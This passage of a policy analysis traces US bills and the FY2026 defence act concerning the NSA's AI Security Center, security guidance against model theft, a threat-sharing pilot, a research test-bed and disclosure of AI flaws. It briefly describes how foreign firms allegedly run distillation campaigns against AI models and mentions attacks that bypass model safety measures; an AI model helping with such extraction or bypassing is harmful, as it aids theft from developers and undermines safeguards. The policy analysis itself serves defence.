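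A developer opposed to regulation might fear that same outcome. H.R. 3919 expressly denies the NSA's findings any regulatory effect, but a future Congress could still cite them. An official NSA statement that some models are too dangerous for companies to guard alone would be a powerful argument for new law.

One can also object from the other side that a voluntary playbook will mostly help the companies that need it least, since a developer racing a competitor may put off following its advice. The sponsors' best answer is probably that Congress can't write sensible requirements until someone has worked out what good security involves, and that the NSA is better equipped to do that than a congressional committee.

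The following summer, when President Trump signed the executive order on early access to frontier models, Gottheimer called it a step in the right direction but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth", according to his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). Although his complaint was about sharing dangerous models with the government rather than securing them against theft, H.R. 3919 is no tougher on companies than the order.

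### The playbook in the intelligence bill

Like the test-bed a year earlier, the playbook soon moved into a larger bill. Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, introduced H.R. 5167 on 8 September 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the version of the bill that the committee approved two days later, contains the playbook in Section 411.

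Most of the text is the same as in H.R. 3919, including the definitions, the five elements and the clause on regulation. The committee made four changes of substance:

| | H.R. 3919 (June 2025) | Section 411 of H.R. 5167 (as reported, November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First report due | 90 days | 180 days |
| Final report due | 270 days | One year |
| Consultation with other agencies | None specified | As appropriate, including Commerce's export control bureau, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Homeland Security and Defense |
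| Measures to consider for a government-run project | Include access control, and contingency and emergency response plans | Access control becomes "network access control"; the contingency and emergency plans are gone |

The longer deadlines are more realistic. The consultation makes sense because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of NIST, works with developers on model testing, and the export control bureau knows about the trade in chips. But the director would decide which agencies were relevant, so none of them could insist on being consulted.

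The change to "network access control" is small but unhelpful. Access control can cover doors and badges as well as passwords, and adding "network" points the NSA toward computers only. Dropping the emergency plans is strange for a study of a facility that the world's best spies would try to enter. Neither change forbids anything, since the list is a minimum and the playbook's third element still covers responses to cyber threats.

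The House Intelligence Committee's report, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), describes Section 411 in only two sentences. They mention work with developers, coordination within the government and the two deadlines, but not the bill's request that the NSA imagine a government-run project.

Democrats lost eight recorded votes on their amendments on 10 September, and the committee then approved the bill by unanimous consent. This shows that no member thought the playbook was worth blocking the bill over, but not that members actively supported it. The cost section of the committee's report records only that the committee asked the Congressional Budget Office for an estimate. Section 411 sets no sum for the work. H.R. 5167 authorises intelligence spending in general, but most of the amounts are in a classified schedule, so the public can't tell whether the NSA would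 have received anything extra for it.

The committee formally reported the bill on 28 November 2025, and it was placed on the Union Calendar, the House's list of bills that involve public money. LegiScan's *US HB5167* lists this as the bill's last action. By then the Senate had a companion to H.R. 3919, led by Todd Young and Mark Kelly, as FedScoop reported. Congress enacted neither version of the playbook, and instead passed a different requirement for guidance, Section 6601 of the December 2025 defence act. If that act had included Section 411, the final report on the playbook would have been due in December 2026.

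H.R. 3919 itself has not left the Intelligence Committee. BillTrack50 lists its last action as its referral on the day it was introduced. Two more Democrats, Josh Harder and Eugene Vindman, have cosponsored it since then. Both House bills expire on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. H.R. 5167 now has little purpose because the fiscal year it was written for ended in September 2026.

On 20 July 2026, the House Intelligence Committee approved an intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 that would "codify and expand" the center's role and strengthen requirements to share information on AI threats (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). The committee's summary of the bill doesn't mention a playbook. It is unclear what "codify" means here, since the center has been in statute since 2024. The committee may mean to write the center's newer tasks into law or to make it harder to close. The bill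 may become law as part of the yearly defence act, which is the usual route according to CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*.

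## The Senate bill of November 2025 and the guidance requirement that became law

On 19 November 2025 Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Mark Kelly (D-Arizona) introduced S. 3202, the Senate companion to H.R. 3919. The U.S. Senate's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) would have required the NSA's director, acting through the AI Security Center or a successor office, to write and distribute "security guidance". News reports called it a playbook bill, but its text never uses that word. On 18 December President Trump signed a defence act whose Section 6601 also requires security guidance. That section is about a page long and omits most of what either bill would have required of the NSA.

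### How S. 3202 differs from the House bill

The most important addition in S. 3202 is sabotage, which the House bill's stated purpose leaves out. The Senate bill covers "theft or sabotage by foreign threat actors". It uses the House bill's long definition of technology theft but doesn't define sabotage, so the NSA would have to decide, for example, whether cutting a data center's power counts as sabotage.

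Young and Kelly also added the AI supply chain. Their definition covers models, the computing environments that train and run them, training and test data, software frameworks, and any other component an AI system needs. The NSA would identify which parts would help a foreign state build its own advanced models, and which would let it expose, corrupt or shut down AI systems. Developers depend on data and hardware from companies whose security they don't control, and they could use that list to decide which suppliers to worry about.

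The Senate bill focuses less on the developers themselves. The first element of the House playbook covers weaknesses in AI data centers and among the companies able to build the most dangerous systems, while the first element in S. 3202 covers weaknesses in the technologies and their supply chain. Data centers fit easily under "computing environments", but the element doesn't clearly cover weaknesses within a company, such as an engineer who reuses a password.

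The bill makes up for much of this in its list of defensive strategies, which must include:

- procedures to protect model weights and other commercially sensitive parts of a model
- ways to reduce insider threats, including staff vetting
- network access control
- counterintelligence and measures against espionage
- other measures against theft or sabotage

H.R. 3919 also covers most of these topics, but only as things to consider when designing a hypothetical government-run AI project. Young and Kelly dropped that project and turned its security measures into advice for existing companies. This change is probably the Senate bill's best feature, because a developer could use advice on vetting its engineers whether or not the government ever builds a model.

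Dropping the study of government involvement also has a drawback, because S. 3202 doesn't assign anyone to work out when companies need the government's help. The bill also has no clause denying the guidance any regulatory effect. In the House bill, that clause applied only to the study, so without the study it had nothing to limit.

Several other changes probably came from Section 411 of H.R. 5167, the version of the playbook that the House Intelligence Committee had approved in September. Like Section 411, S. 3202 sets deadlines of 180 days for the first report to the intelligence committees and 365 days for the last. It also names the same four agencies for the NSA to consult as appropriate and uses the same narrow phrase, "network access control".

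Under the Senate bill, the NSA would still have to interview experts, hold roundtables and visit AI companies' development sites, but its required review of industry documents would cover only "publicly available" ones. This limit makes little practical difference, because H.R. 3919 doesn't let the NSA demand internal documents either, and a company could still hand them over during a visit. Those internal documents, such as audits and penetration test results, are much more informative than published security policies. The Senate bill also lacks H.R. 3919's exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so officials might have to plan their expert panels carefully to avoid the rules on open meetings.

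Under one new provision, the guidance would have to include "classified materials for conducting security briefings for service providers". This could have helped developers more than any published advice. Under the House bill, companies might never have seen the classified part of the playbook. S. 3202 at least implies that companies will be briefed, though it doesn't require the briefings, provide clearances for attendees, or define "service providers". The term might mean AI developers, or only the cloud companies that rent computing power to them.

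The bill gives the NSA direction, but no new powers and no money for the work, and it would not have the agency monitor anyone's network for attacks. Its sponsors promised somewhat more. In FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill*, Kelly said the legislation "gets the NSA prepared to spot attacks early", and Young said it would give the agency's staff the tools and direction they need.

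The copy of the bill on Young's website leaves the committee's name blank. A bill about the NSA would ordinarily go to the Intelligence Committee, where both sponsors sit. In February 2026, AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the bill as proposed. Like the House bills, it expires on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### The test-bed in the Senate's intelligence bill

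Four months before S. 3202, the Senate Intelligence Committee had backed a different role for the center. Its intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2026, S. 2342, would have restored the research test-bed that Congress left out of Section 6504. Mark Warner, by then the committee's vice chairman, proposed the test-bed as an amendment, and the committee adopted it by voice vote in a batch of more than thirty amendments. The committee approved the whole bill 15 to 2 on 15 July 2025, with Young and Kelly in favour, according to its report. Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas), the chairman, sent the bill to the full Senate two days later.

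The new test-bed, in Section 607, kept the subsidy, the access for other agencies and the limits on publication from the 2024 design. There were three changes:

- The NSA would have worked with the Energy Department to use the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. The 2024 bills had relied on resources from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had since revoked.
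- The duty to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute was gone.
- The section on access to proprietary models said outright that it applied only if companies had "voluntarily provided" them.

The last change made explicit what the 2024 bills had implied by requiring consent. The committee's report describes the test-bed as a way to support partnerships with "frontier AI firms and researchers", but the bill gives frontier firms no special role.

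The final act left out the test-bed and put guidance against theft in its place. Section 6504 lists the center's functions, and the third was a catch-all for anything else the director considers appropriate. Section 607 would have made the catch-all the fourth function and inserted the test-bed as the third. Section 6601 also makes the catch-all the fourth function, but inserts the guidance as the third. The negotiators seem to have kept the structure of Warner's amendment and replaced the function it would have added.

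The new contents are closest to S. 3202. Both texts cover theft, sabotage and the supply chain, and both describe defence with the five verbs that were the original headings of NIST's widely used Cybersecurity Framework: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The House playbook has none of these features in that form. The Senate bill's sponsors, Young and Kelly, may have supplied the wording to the negotiators or introduced a fuller version of a text that was already circulating. Either is plausible, because both senators sat on one of the two committees doing the negotiating.

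Section 6601 lets the NSA's director collaborate with outsiders on "model safety and security", including by providing computing resources. That phrase may be left over from the test-bed, because researchers need a lot of computing power to attack a large model but not to write a guidance document.

### What the negotiators said, and what they left unsaid

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* doesn't mention the test-bed or Section 6601. It discusses only how intelligence agencies should share, evaluate and buy AI.

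That silence is more informative than it was in 2024, because the negotiators used this statement to save parts of several other Senate provisions that they had cut from the law. For instance, S. 2342 would have required counterintelligence support for the Treasury's networks and a report on the secure mobile systems that intelligence agencies use. Neither requirement is in the act, but the statement directs officials to do both. The negotiators could also have used the statement to tell the NSA to plan or study a test-bed, but they didn't do so publicly. A classified annex describes their decisions in more detail.

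As in 2024, the statement orders agencies to follow all "direction" in earlier committee reports. This probably doesn't revive the test-bed, because the Senate report mentions it only outside the part headed "Committee Comments and Direction". For similar reasons, the House report's short description of the playbook probably doesn't revive the playbook's deadlines.

The negotiators evidently had no general objection to examining models in secure computing environments, since in Section 6603 they told the intelligence community to set standards for one where agencies can test models before buying them. The remaining possible explanations are the same as in 2024: the cost of the subsidy and reluctance at the NSA to host outsiders.

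### What Section 6601 requires

Section 6601 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives the center another function, developing guidance "to defend artificial intelligence technologies from technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The NSA's director must do three things when writing the guidance.

First, the director must identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI technologies. Like the bills, the requirement focuses on problems unique to protecting these technologies from theft or sabotage and places less emphasis on a company's ordinary weaknesses.

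The director must also identify the parts of the supply chain, or of the process of developing and selling AI, that would help a hostile state if it gained access to them. The House bill and S. 3202 would have limited this to parts that would "meaningfully contribute" to the state's progress. Section 6601 drops "meaningfully", so the list could be longer and less useful for setting priorities. But it also adds the "development or product lifecycle", which is an improvement because the NSA can look at how a company handles a model from the first experiments to its release.

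The last task is to identify strategies for dealing with "nation-state adversary cyber threats". Section 6601 doesn't mention model weights, insiders, staff vetting or counterintelligence. The NSA may cover all of them, since bribing an engineer to copy the weights is theft, but it could also meet the requirement by writing only about hacking.

The director must then publish the guidance at "unclassified or classified levels" and share it with the agencies, researchers and companies the director considers appropriate. In principle, the NSA could comply by giving a classified document to a few cleared people. That might be the right choice for details of how a particular foreign service operates, but a small developer with no cleared staff could not read it.

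The director "may" collaborate with companies "on a voluntary basis", so the work is optional for both sides. The text makes only publication of the guidance mandatory, although AGORA's summary, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), also describes the collaboration and later updates to the guidance as requirements.

Section 1513 of the same act directs the development of physical and cybersecurity requirements for the Defense Department's purchases of certain AI systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Companies that want those contracts will have a commercial reason to comply. Section 6601 also covers developers that don't sell to the military, but it offers only advice.

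### What fell away

| | H.R. 3919 (House, June 2025) | S. 3202 (Senate, November 2025) | Section 6601 (law, December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threats | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft, with sabotage included in the required analysis |
| Attackers | States and other highly resourced actors | States and other highly resourced actors | "Nation-state adversaries" |
| Which AI it covers | Systems that would pose a grave national security threat if stolen | Same | "Advanced" AI, undefined |
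| Weights and insiders | Named in the study of a government-run project | Named in the advice for protecting AI | Not named |
| Study of a government-run project | Yes | No | No |
| Engagement with developers | Required | Required | Optional |
| Visits to AI facilities | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |
| Public version | Required | Required | At the director's discretion |
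| Computing resources for outsiders | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Allowed |

The most damaging loss is probably the requirement to engage with developers, because the NSA knows little about how they protect themselves. Under either bill, the NSA would have had to ask developers for visits. They could have refused, but even a refusal would have been informative. Under Section 6601, the agency can write its guidance without speaking to any developer.

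The missing deadlines matter nearly as much, because without them the NSA can't be late. If Congress had enacted H.R. 3919's timetable on the day it enacted Section 6601, the final report would have been due in mid-September 2026. Under S. 3202's timetable, a first report would have been due in June and a final one on 18 December 2026. The intelligence committees can still ask about progress in hearings or in private, but they have to raise the matter themselves, and the public might not hear the answer.

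The missing threshold is less of a problem. Under the bills, the NSA's director would have decided which systems were dangerous enough to count, which could have taken time that might be better spent on advice. Without that step, the NSA can help a developer before its models become a grave threat, when security is cheapest to build in. The risk is that guidance for every sort of "advanced" AI becomes too general for the few companies that foreign intelligence services most want to steal from.

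The law covers fewer kinds of attackers than the bills do, however. Both bills cover rich criminal groups, but Section 6601 covers them only if they work for a hostile state. Most defences against a state would also work against criminals, so this difference may not change the guidance much.

A clear advantage of Section 6601 over the bills is that it makes guidance against theft a continuing function of the center and expressly allows updates, whereas the NSA could have delivered the House playbook just once. But both bills assign the work to the center "or successor office", and Section 6601 does not include those words. If the director closes the center, which is allowed from December 2027, the duty would probably end too.

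### Has the NSA published the guidance?

As of early December 2026, the NSA does not appear to have published any document that it identifies as the guidance required by Section 6601. It may have shared a classified version, which the law allows. It has published a good deal on AI security since 2025, some through the center and much with other agencies.

Two of these papers came too early to count towards the requirement, because Trump signed the defence act on 18 December 2025. According to the NSA's news page, the center released its joint guidance on data security on 22 May 2025, and the NSA and its partners published principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as factory machinery, on 3 December 2025.

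In March 2026 the NSA published guidance on risks in the AI supply chain, though its focus seems to differ from that of Section 6601. The paper explains how data, models, software, hardware and outside services can introduce weaknesses into AI systems, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. In Section 6601, Congress also wanted to know which parts of the chain would help a foreign state catch up. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* says the paper is meant to be read alongside general advice on supply-chain security and earlier documents such as *Deploying AI Systems Securely*.

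On 30 April the NSA, Australia's cyber security agency and others released the next paper, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The NSA (2026) describes it as a guide to the risks of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Its title suggests it is meant for organisations adopting these systems rather than the companies building them. In June the heads of the Five Eyes' cyber agencies issued a joint statement urging swift action on AI's effect on cyber risk. The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

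The document closest to what Congress asked for is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of using American models to train their own. They say the companies extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, beginning in late 2024 or earlier.

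According to the advisory, the companies spread their requests over several routes, including cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is, and switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one. They also use a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", to get around geographic restrictions. Some try to extract a model's written reasoning as well as its answers, and some check the quality of what they receive in case the developer has deliberately made it worse. A developer could use these details to look for suspicious accounts, and the agencies also recommend countermeasures.

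Even so, it would be a stretch to call this the guidance required by Section 6601. It deals with one way of taking a model's value, and a developer worried about stolen weights or a recruited employee would need different advice. It isn't even certain that Section 6601 covers distillation. Both bills define theft to include exploiting public interfaces, but the law doesn't define it. And the agencies blame companies acting "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than saying that the Chinese state directed them. (None of this stops the NSA from issuing the warning, since it doesn't need Section 6601 to do so.)

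In October 2026 the center joined NIST's AI center, CISA and others in publishing practices for preparing for and managing AI incidents. The NSA (2026) calls the center the "Super Intelligence Security Center" in the announcement, following Trump's order on terminology. This advice could help with the "respond" and "recover" parts of Section 6601's list.

None of these papers appears to combine all three required elements for the companies that train the most advanced models, though the NSA could argue that together the papers meet much of the requirement. Without a report to Congress, the public has no official account of which parts the NSA considers finished.

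## The Senate intelligence bill for fiscal 2027: sharing threat intelligence and reviving the test-bed

On 20 May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 3 to send S. 4615, its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), to the full Senate. The bill would give the center two new jobs: sharing intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies (Section 701) and running the research test-bed that Congress left out of the laws of 2024 and 2025 (Section 704). Section 710 would have the NSA's director review how the government decides whether to reveal flaws in AI systems.

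The intelligence-sharing pilot would probably improve developers' security the most. In 2024 the committee proposed threat briefings for AI companies without naming an agency to give them, and Congress dropped the idea. The fiscal 2027 bill would give the job to the AI Security Center.

### Who could join the pilot

The NSA's director would have 180 days to set up the pilot. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the pilot would have to start by the end of June 2027. It would run for three years, and companies could choose whether to take part. Its stated aim is to find out whether the NSA can share such intelligence securely and whether it should.

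A company could join only if it were a "covered person". The bill defines this as a United States citizen who develops, deploys or operates AI models or "critical enabling infrastructure" and provides those services to the Defense Department or an intelligence agency.

S. 4615 requires participants in the pilot to be U.S. citizens. Some federal statutes treat certain corporations as citizens, but this bill has no rule for deciding which companies count, so on a literal reading only individual Americans could join. The committee clearly meant companies. The bill's definition of "cleared industry personnel" refers to a covered person's employees, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the pilot as sharing intelligence with frontier AI developers. The NSA would presumably admit any company incorporated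 in the United States, but a few extra words in the bill would remove the doubt.

In practice, the requirement to have a government customer would matter more. OpenAI would qualify because it trains models and the Defense Department announced a contract with it in June 2025, but it would have to keep a defence or intelligence customer to remain eligible.

Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, would probably not qualify for the pilot. The company said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligent system. While it keeps to that plan, it has nothing to sell to the Pentagon, so the center could not include it even if the NSA learned that a foreign service was trying to steal its research.

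The hardest case is Anthropic, which the Pentagon designated a supply-chain risk. Their dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

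The designation wouldn't automatically keep Anthropic out of the pilot, because a single intelligence customer outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA, would qualify it. But the definition is in the present tense, so past contracts wouldn't count. It also doesn't specify whether a company qualifies if its models reach the government only through another contractor. If Anthropic has no qualifying customer, the center would have to exclude it, even though the NSA listed its models in September among the targets of Chinese distillation.

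The bill forbids the director to exclude a covered person because of the political or ideological views of the company or its staff. This would protect Anthropic only if it already met the definition of a covered person. An agency that disliked a developer's views could end the developer's contract, and the developer might then no longer be covered. The director could also cite the supply-chain designation as a security reason for excluding Anthropic, and the ban on judging viewpoints doesn't clearly prevent that.

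The competition rule has a similar problem. The director may not choose participants in a way that gives one covered person an advantage over another, but covered persons as a group would still have an advantage over developers with no government business.

Companies that met the definition would also have to satisfy criteria the director sets. These could include how relevant the company is to national security, how well it can protect secrets, how mature its cybersecurity is, and whether it has staff with security clearances or is willing to get more staff cleared. Withholding secrets from a company that would leak them is reasonable, but a developer with poor security may be the one that most needs a warning. The bill doesn't create a way to help such a developer reach the required standard.

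### What the center could share

The bill's definition of "threat information" is long, and covers five kinds:

- foreign adversaries' use of American AI products or research for influence campaigns, hacking, weapons design or surveillance
- threats from those countries, including signs that someone has compromised a company's network, an AI system or its supply chain
- attempts to get into a company's systems by stealth or fraud to take its technology, including by extracting a model's capabilities
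- sabotage of AI systems or their supply chain
- observations and concerns from vendors and researchers about such activity

This would be much more useful to a developer than most of what Congress has considered. The phrase about extracting capabilities clearly covers distillation, while it is unclear whether Section 6601 does. The definition also covers sabotage, and its wording on stealthy access is broad enough to include recruited employees as well as hackers. However, Section 701 does not define "foreign adversary countries" or "foreign entities of concern", though it refers to both.

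The center could pass information to one company at a time, set up exchanges among several companies, or use another mechanism that the director runs or oversees. Group exchanges could be especially useful against distillation. When one developer blocks a network of suspicious accounts, the people behind it may move to a competitor, and a shared warning could reach that competitor before they do.

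The NSA often classifies a warning to hide how it learned of the threat. Suppose it intercepts a message in which foreign hackers discuss a particular server at an AI company. The company needs to know which server and what to look for, but not whose message the NSA intercepted. Section 701 would therefore require the center to write procedures for tailoring intelligence, removing sensitive details from it, or lowering its classification.

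The bill suggests using a "tear line", a division in a report below which the author repeats the useful facts in a form that more people may read. Other suggested methods include separate summaries and classified annexes for staff with clearances. The center would also have to set rules for how companies handle and store the intelligence, with audits to check compliance. Those audits would cover how a company handles government secrets but would not have to cover the systems that hold its model weights.

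The biggest weakness is that the center would not have to share any particular information. The bill sets no minimum number of briefings and no deadline for passing on an urgent warning. By comparison, the House Intelligence Committee's bill for the same year includes a pilot in which one state government would receive monthly unclassified briefings on cyber threats, according to CyberScoop. Under Section 701, the center could write procedures, admit a few companies and still share very little with them for three years.

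The center would have to evaluate the pilot continuously and report to the intelligence committees at least 90 days before the pilot ended. The report would cover the pilot's effectiveness, its safeguards, the extent of participation, and whether to extend, change or end it. It would have to be unclassified but could have a classified annex. The committees would get no interim report, so they would have to rely on their ordinary oversight to discover whether the pilot was failing in its first year.

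### What companies could do with the intelligence

A company could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or reduce malicious foreign activity that exploits access to American AI systems and infrastructure. It couldn't share the intelligence with anyone except another covered person or an intelligence agency, unless the director gave express permission through the center.

That restriction could slow the response to an intrusion. A developer that learns of an intruder will often call an outside firm that specialises in removing hackers, and may also want help from CISA, which is not an intelligence agency. If the firm isn't a covered person, the developer would need permission before sharing the intelligence with either of them. The center could avoid delays by granting permission in advance, but the bill doesn't require it to.

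The pilot covers both "intelligence" and "threat information", but the restrictions on use and disclosure apply only to "intelligence". A list of internet addresses used by hackers might be threat information but not intelligence, in which case a company could share it freely. The committee may have intended this, or it may have used the two terms carelessly. Either way, the center's rules would need to specify which kind companies were receiving.

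Companies could also report attacks to the government under Section 701. Officials would have to withhold the reported information from requests made under federal and state freedom of information laws. Sharing the information would not waive a company's trade secret protection or any legal privilege.

These protections deal with publicity, but a company's lawyers may worry more about how the government itself uses the information. Section 701 doesn't stop an agency from using a company's admission of poor security in an investigation of, or lawsuit against, that company. The limit on permissible uses may not prevent this either, because it covers intelligence shared under the pilot, and a company's account of its own failings may not count as intelligence. A cautious developer might therefore accept every briefing but share little about its own security.

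The bill would also limit any sharing mechanism to passing on intelligence and threat information. The mechanism could not "establish standards, requirements, or best practices" for developing or deploying AI, and taking part in the pilot wouldn't count as government approval of a company's products.

Standards and requirements are banned because companies will talk more openly to an agency that isn't writing rules for them. Extending the ban to best practices goes further than it needs to. An analyst who tells a developer how a foreign group steals passwords would usually add what has worked against that group elsewhere. That advice is probably still allowed when it concerns one threat and one company, but a cautious official might leave it out. The center could publish general advice separately under Section 6601, which the pilot would not affect.

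### A second route for companies outside the pilot

In its report of 5 August, the Senate Intelligence Committee also told the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates the government's work against foreign spies, and the FBI's counterintelligence division to write and carry out a joint strategy. Under it, they would give threat intelligence and defensive briefings to AI model developers, infrastructure providers and researchers, and invite them to report threats voluntarily. The committee set no citizenship condition for this sharing and did not require a government customer. The committee's description of what companies might report closely matches the five kinds of threat information in Section 701.

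Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic could receive briefings this way. The committee said it had "repeatedly heard that a gap exists" in how the government engages leading AI firms on counterintelligence risks. It also argued that faster security clearances, or one-time permission to see particular secrets, would greatly improve the country's ability to counter threats to commercial AI.

A committee report isn't law, however, and this direction sets no deadline. The direction also doesn't mention the AI Security Center, so a developer could have one contact at the NSA and others at the FBI and the counterintelligence center. The committee encouraged the two agencies to use existing channels for sharing information, which might limit the confusion.

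### The test-bed returns

Section 704 keeps the main features of the 2024 test-bed, including the subsidy for outside researchers and the requirement that vendors consent. It adds testing before release and security guidance based on the results.

The 2024 design would have let researchers study proprietary models but did not specify when. Section 704 includes "pre-deployment testing", so a developer could let the center test a model before releasing it. If researchers found a way to manipulate the model, the developer could fix the flaw before any customer, or a foreign intelligence service posing as one, got access.

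An unreleased model is also a more attractive target for spies. As in 2024, the bill leaves open whether the researchers would get the model's weights or only a connection to it.

The test-bed would be open to "private sector" researchers, who could work for a competing developer. A vendor could make its consent depend on who would see the model, but the bill doesn't give vendors a specific right to approve researchers. The limits on publication, unchanged from 2024, would offer some protection.

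The director would have to share guidance based on the tests, and vendors could choose whether to act on it. The guidance would cover security threats to the models and the danger that foreign actors might use the models for hacking, weapons development or surveillance. A developer might therefore receive advice about refusing dangerous requests as well as resisting attacks.

The guidance replaces the 2024 design's "contractual incentives" as the reason for vendors to take part, and even a developer with no government business might value it. The text doesn't expressly provide for sharing the guidance with the vendor that supplied the model, although its stated purpose implies this. The text also sets no deadline for the guidance. Developers release new models every few months, so advice that arrives after a model's release would lose much of its value.

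Section 704 would go further than the early access under Executive Order 14409 by including outside researchers and covering models of any capability. Academics might find weaknesses that government testers miss, because they could spend months on an unusual kind of attack that no agency had asked about. The bill doesn't explain how the two arrangements would fit together, and a developer short of time before a release might agree to only one.

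### Drafting problems

Section 704 requires the director to use, as far as practicable, the computing infrastructure and other resources provided under section 5.2 of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, sixteen months before the committee approved the bill. The committee had already corrected this mistake in its 2025 version of the test-bed, which relied on the National AI Research Resource instead, but the new bill returns to the 2024 wording.

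The error wouldn't stop the NSA from building a test-bed. The director doesn't have to use these resources where that is impracticable, and some projects that began under Biden's order outlived it. But the instruction was meant to keep costs down, and no new resources can come from a revoked order. The bill doesn't set aside money for the test-bed, so unless the classified budget provides for it, the NSA would have to find the money for the computers and the researchers' subsidy elsewhere.

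The numbering is also wrong. S. 4615 would renumber the center's third function as the fourth and insert the test-bed as the new third, without accounting for Section 6601's changes to the list. If Congress passed Section 704 as written, the guidance against theft would become number 4, which is already the catch-all's number, so the center would have two functions numbered 4.

The duplicate number probably wouldn't change the law's effect. Section 704 doesn't repeal the guidance or the catch-all, and a court would have little reason to think that Congress meant to remove either. The editors who compile federal statutes can add a note about the duplication until Congress fixes it.

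The bill also contains smaller errors. Section 704 refers to the "testing of to proprietary third-party models", apparently because someone added the words about testing to an old sentence without deleting "to". In Section 701, the deadline for the report on the pilot cites the paragraph on choosing participants instead of the one on the pilot's length. All of these errors are easy to correct, and negotiators usually revise such texts anyway, but they suggest that the committee reused old drafts without checking them against current law.

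A more serious problem is that the director could close the center while the pilot was running. Section 6504 allows closure from 23 December 2027, when a pilot that started in June 2027 would be six months old. Section 701 requires the director to run the pilot through the center for three years, and its definition of the center does not mention a successor office. Closing the center during the pilot would therefore seem to violate section 701, even though section 6504 allows it. Congress could solve this by suspending the closure power during the pilot or allowing another NSA office to take over the pilot.

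### When to disclose flaws in AI systems

American intelligence agencies sometimes discover a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about. They can tell the maker, which can then protect its customers, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on foreign targets. Officials from several agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current public rules date from November 2017. "Equities" here means the competing interests at stake.

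Section 710 would require the NSA's director to evaluate, within 90 days, whether the process works for flaws in AI systems. The bill's definition of such flaws keeps most of the 2024 bill's examples and adds theft or extraction of a model and attacks that bypass a model's safety measures or access controls.

AI flaws are hard to fit into a process designed for ordinary software. A typical software flaw is a specific mistake that the maker can correct with an update, but a way of tricking a model may have thousands of variations, and blocking one may leave the rest. The same trick may also work on models from several companies. If officials had to review every variation and notify every affected developer, the work could overwhelm both them and the companies. The Senate Intelligence Committee anticipated this, and its bill would require the director to report whether including AI flaws would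 produce an "unduly large volume of notifications" and how to manage it.

If the director found that the existing process was inadequate for AI flaws and that the public interest justified reviewing them, the director would have 30 days to set up a way to review them. Developers could then receive warnings about weaknesses the NSA had found in their models, such as an unnoticed way for outsiders to extract a model's capabilities.

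The agency making the decision would have a reason to avoid disclosure, because a trick that works on an American model may also work on a model that a foreign army uses. The director would have to consult the CIA and the FBI, which may also want to keep some flaws secret. The bill doesn't name CISA or NIST, whose work is mainly defensive, but the director could choose to consult them.

Section 710 also covers flaws that AI systems find in ordinary software. The director would brief the intelligence committees on how many such flaws there are, how the numbers affect the disclosure process, and whether faster discovery by outside attackers changes the case for disclosure. Faster discovery probably strengthens that case, because keeping a flaw secret is most useful when nobody else is likely to find it. If a foreign state with a capable model could find the same flaw next week, the NSA gains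 little by delaying disclosure, and American companies stay exposed in the meantime. AI developers' networks also run on ordinary software, so this briefing could eventually matter as much to their security as the review of AI flaws.

### Objections in the committee

Three Democrats, Ron Wyden, Martin Heinrich and Jon Ossoff, voted against the bill, but none published an objection to the center's new work. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's report, Wyden and Heinrich said that the committee had prevented debate on certain classified activities and that the activities themselves concerned them. Nothing in their statement suggests a connection with AI, though the public can't rule one out because the activities are secret. Ossoff gave no explanation in the report.

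Wyden also objected that the bill would end Senate confirmation for the director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center while giving the director new responsibilities in the Commerce Department. This objection doesn't affect the AI Security Center, but it does affect the briefings for AI companies, because the director is one of the two officials whom the committee told to organise them. The same argument applies to the director's handling of sensitive information from AI developers.

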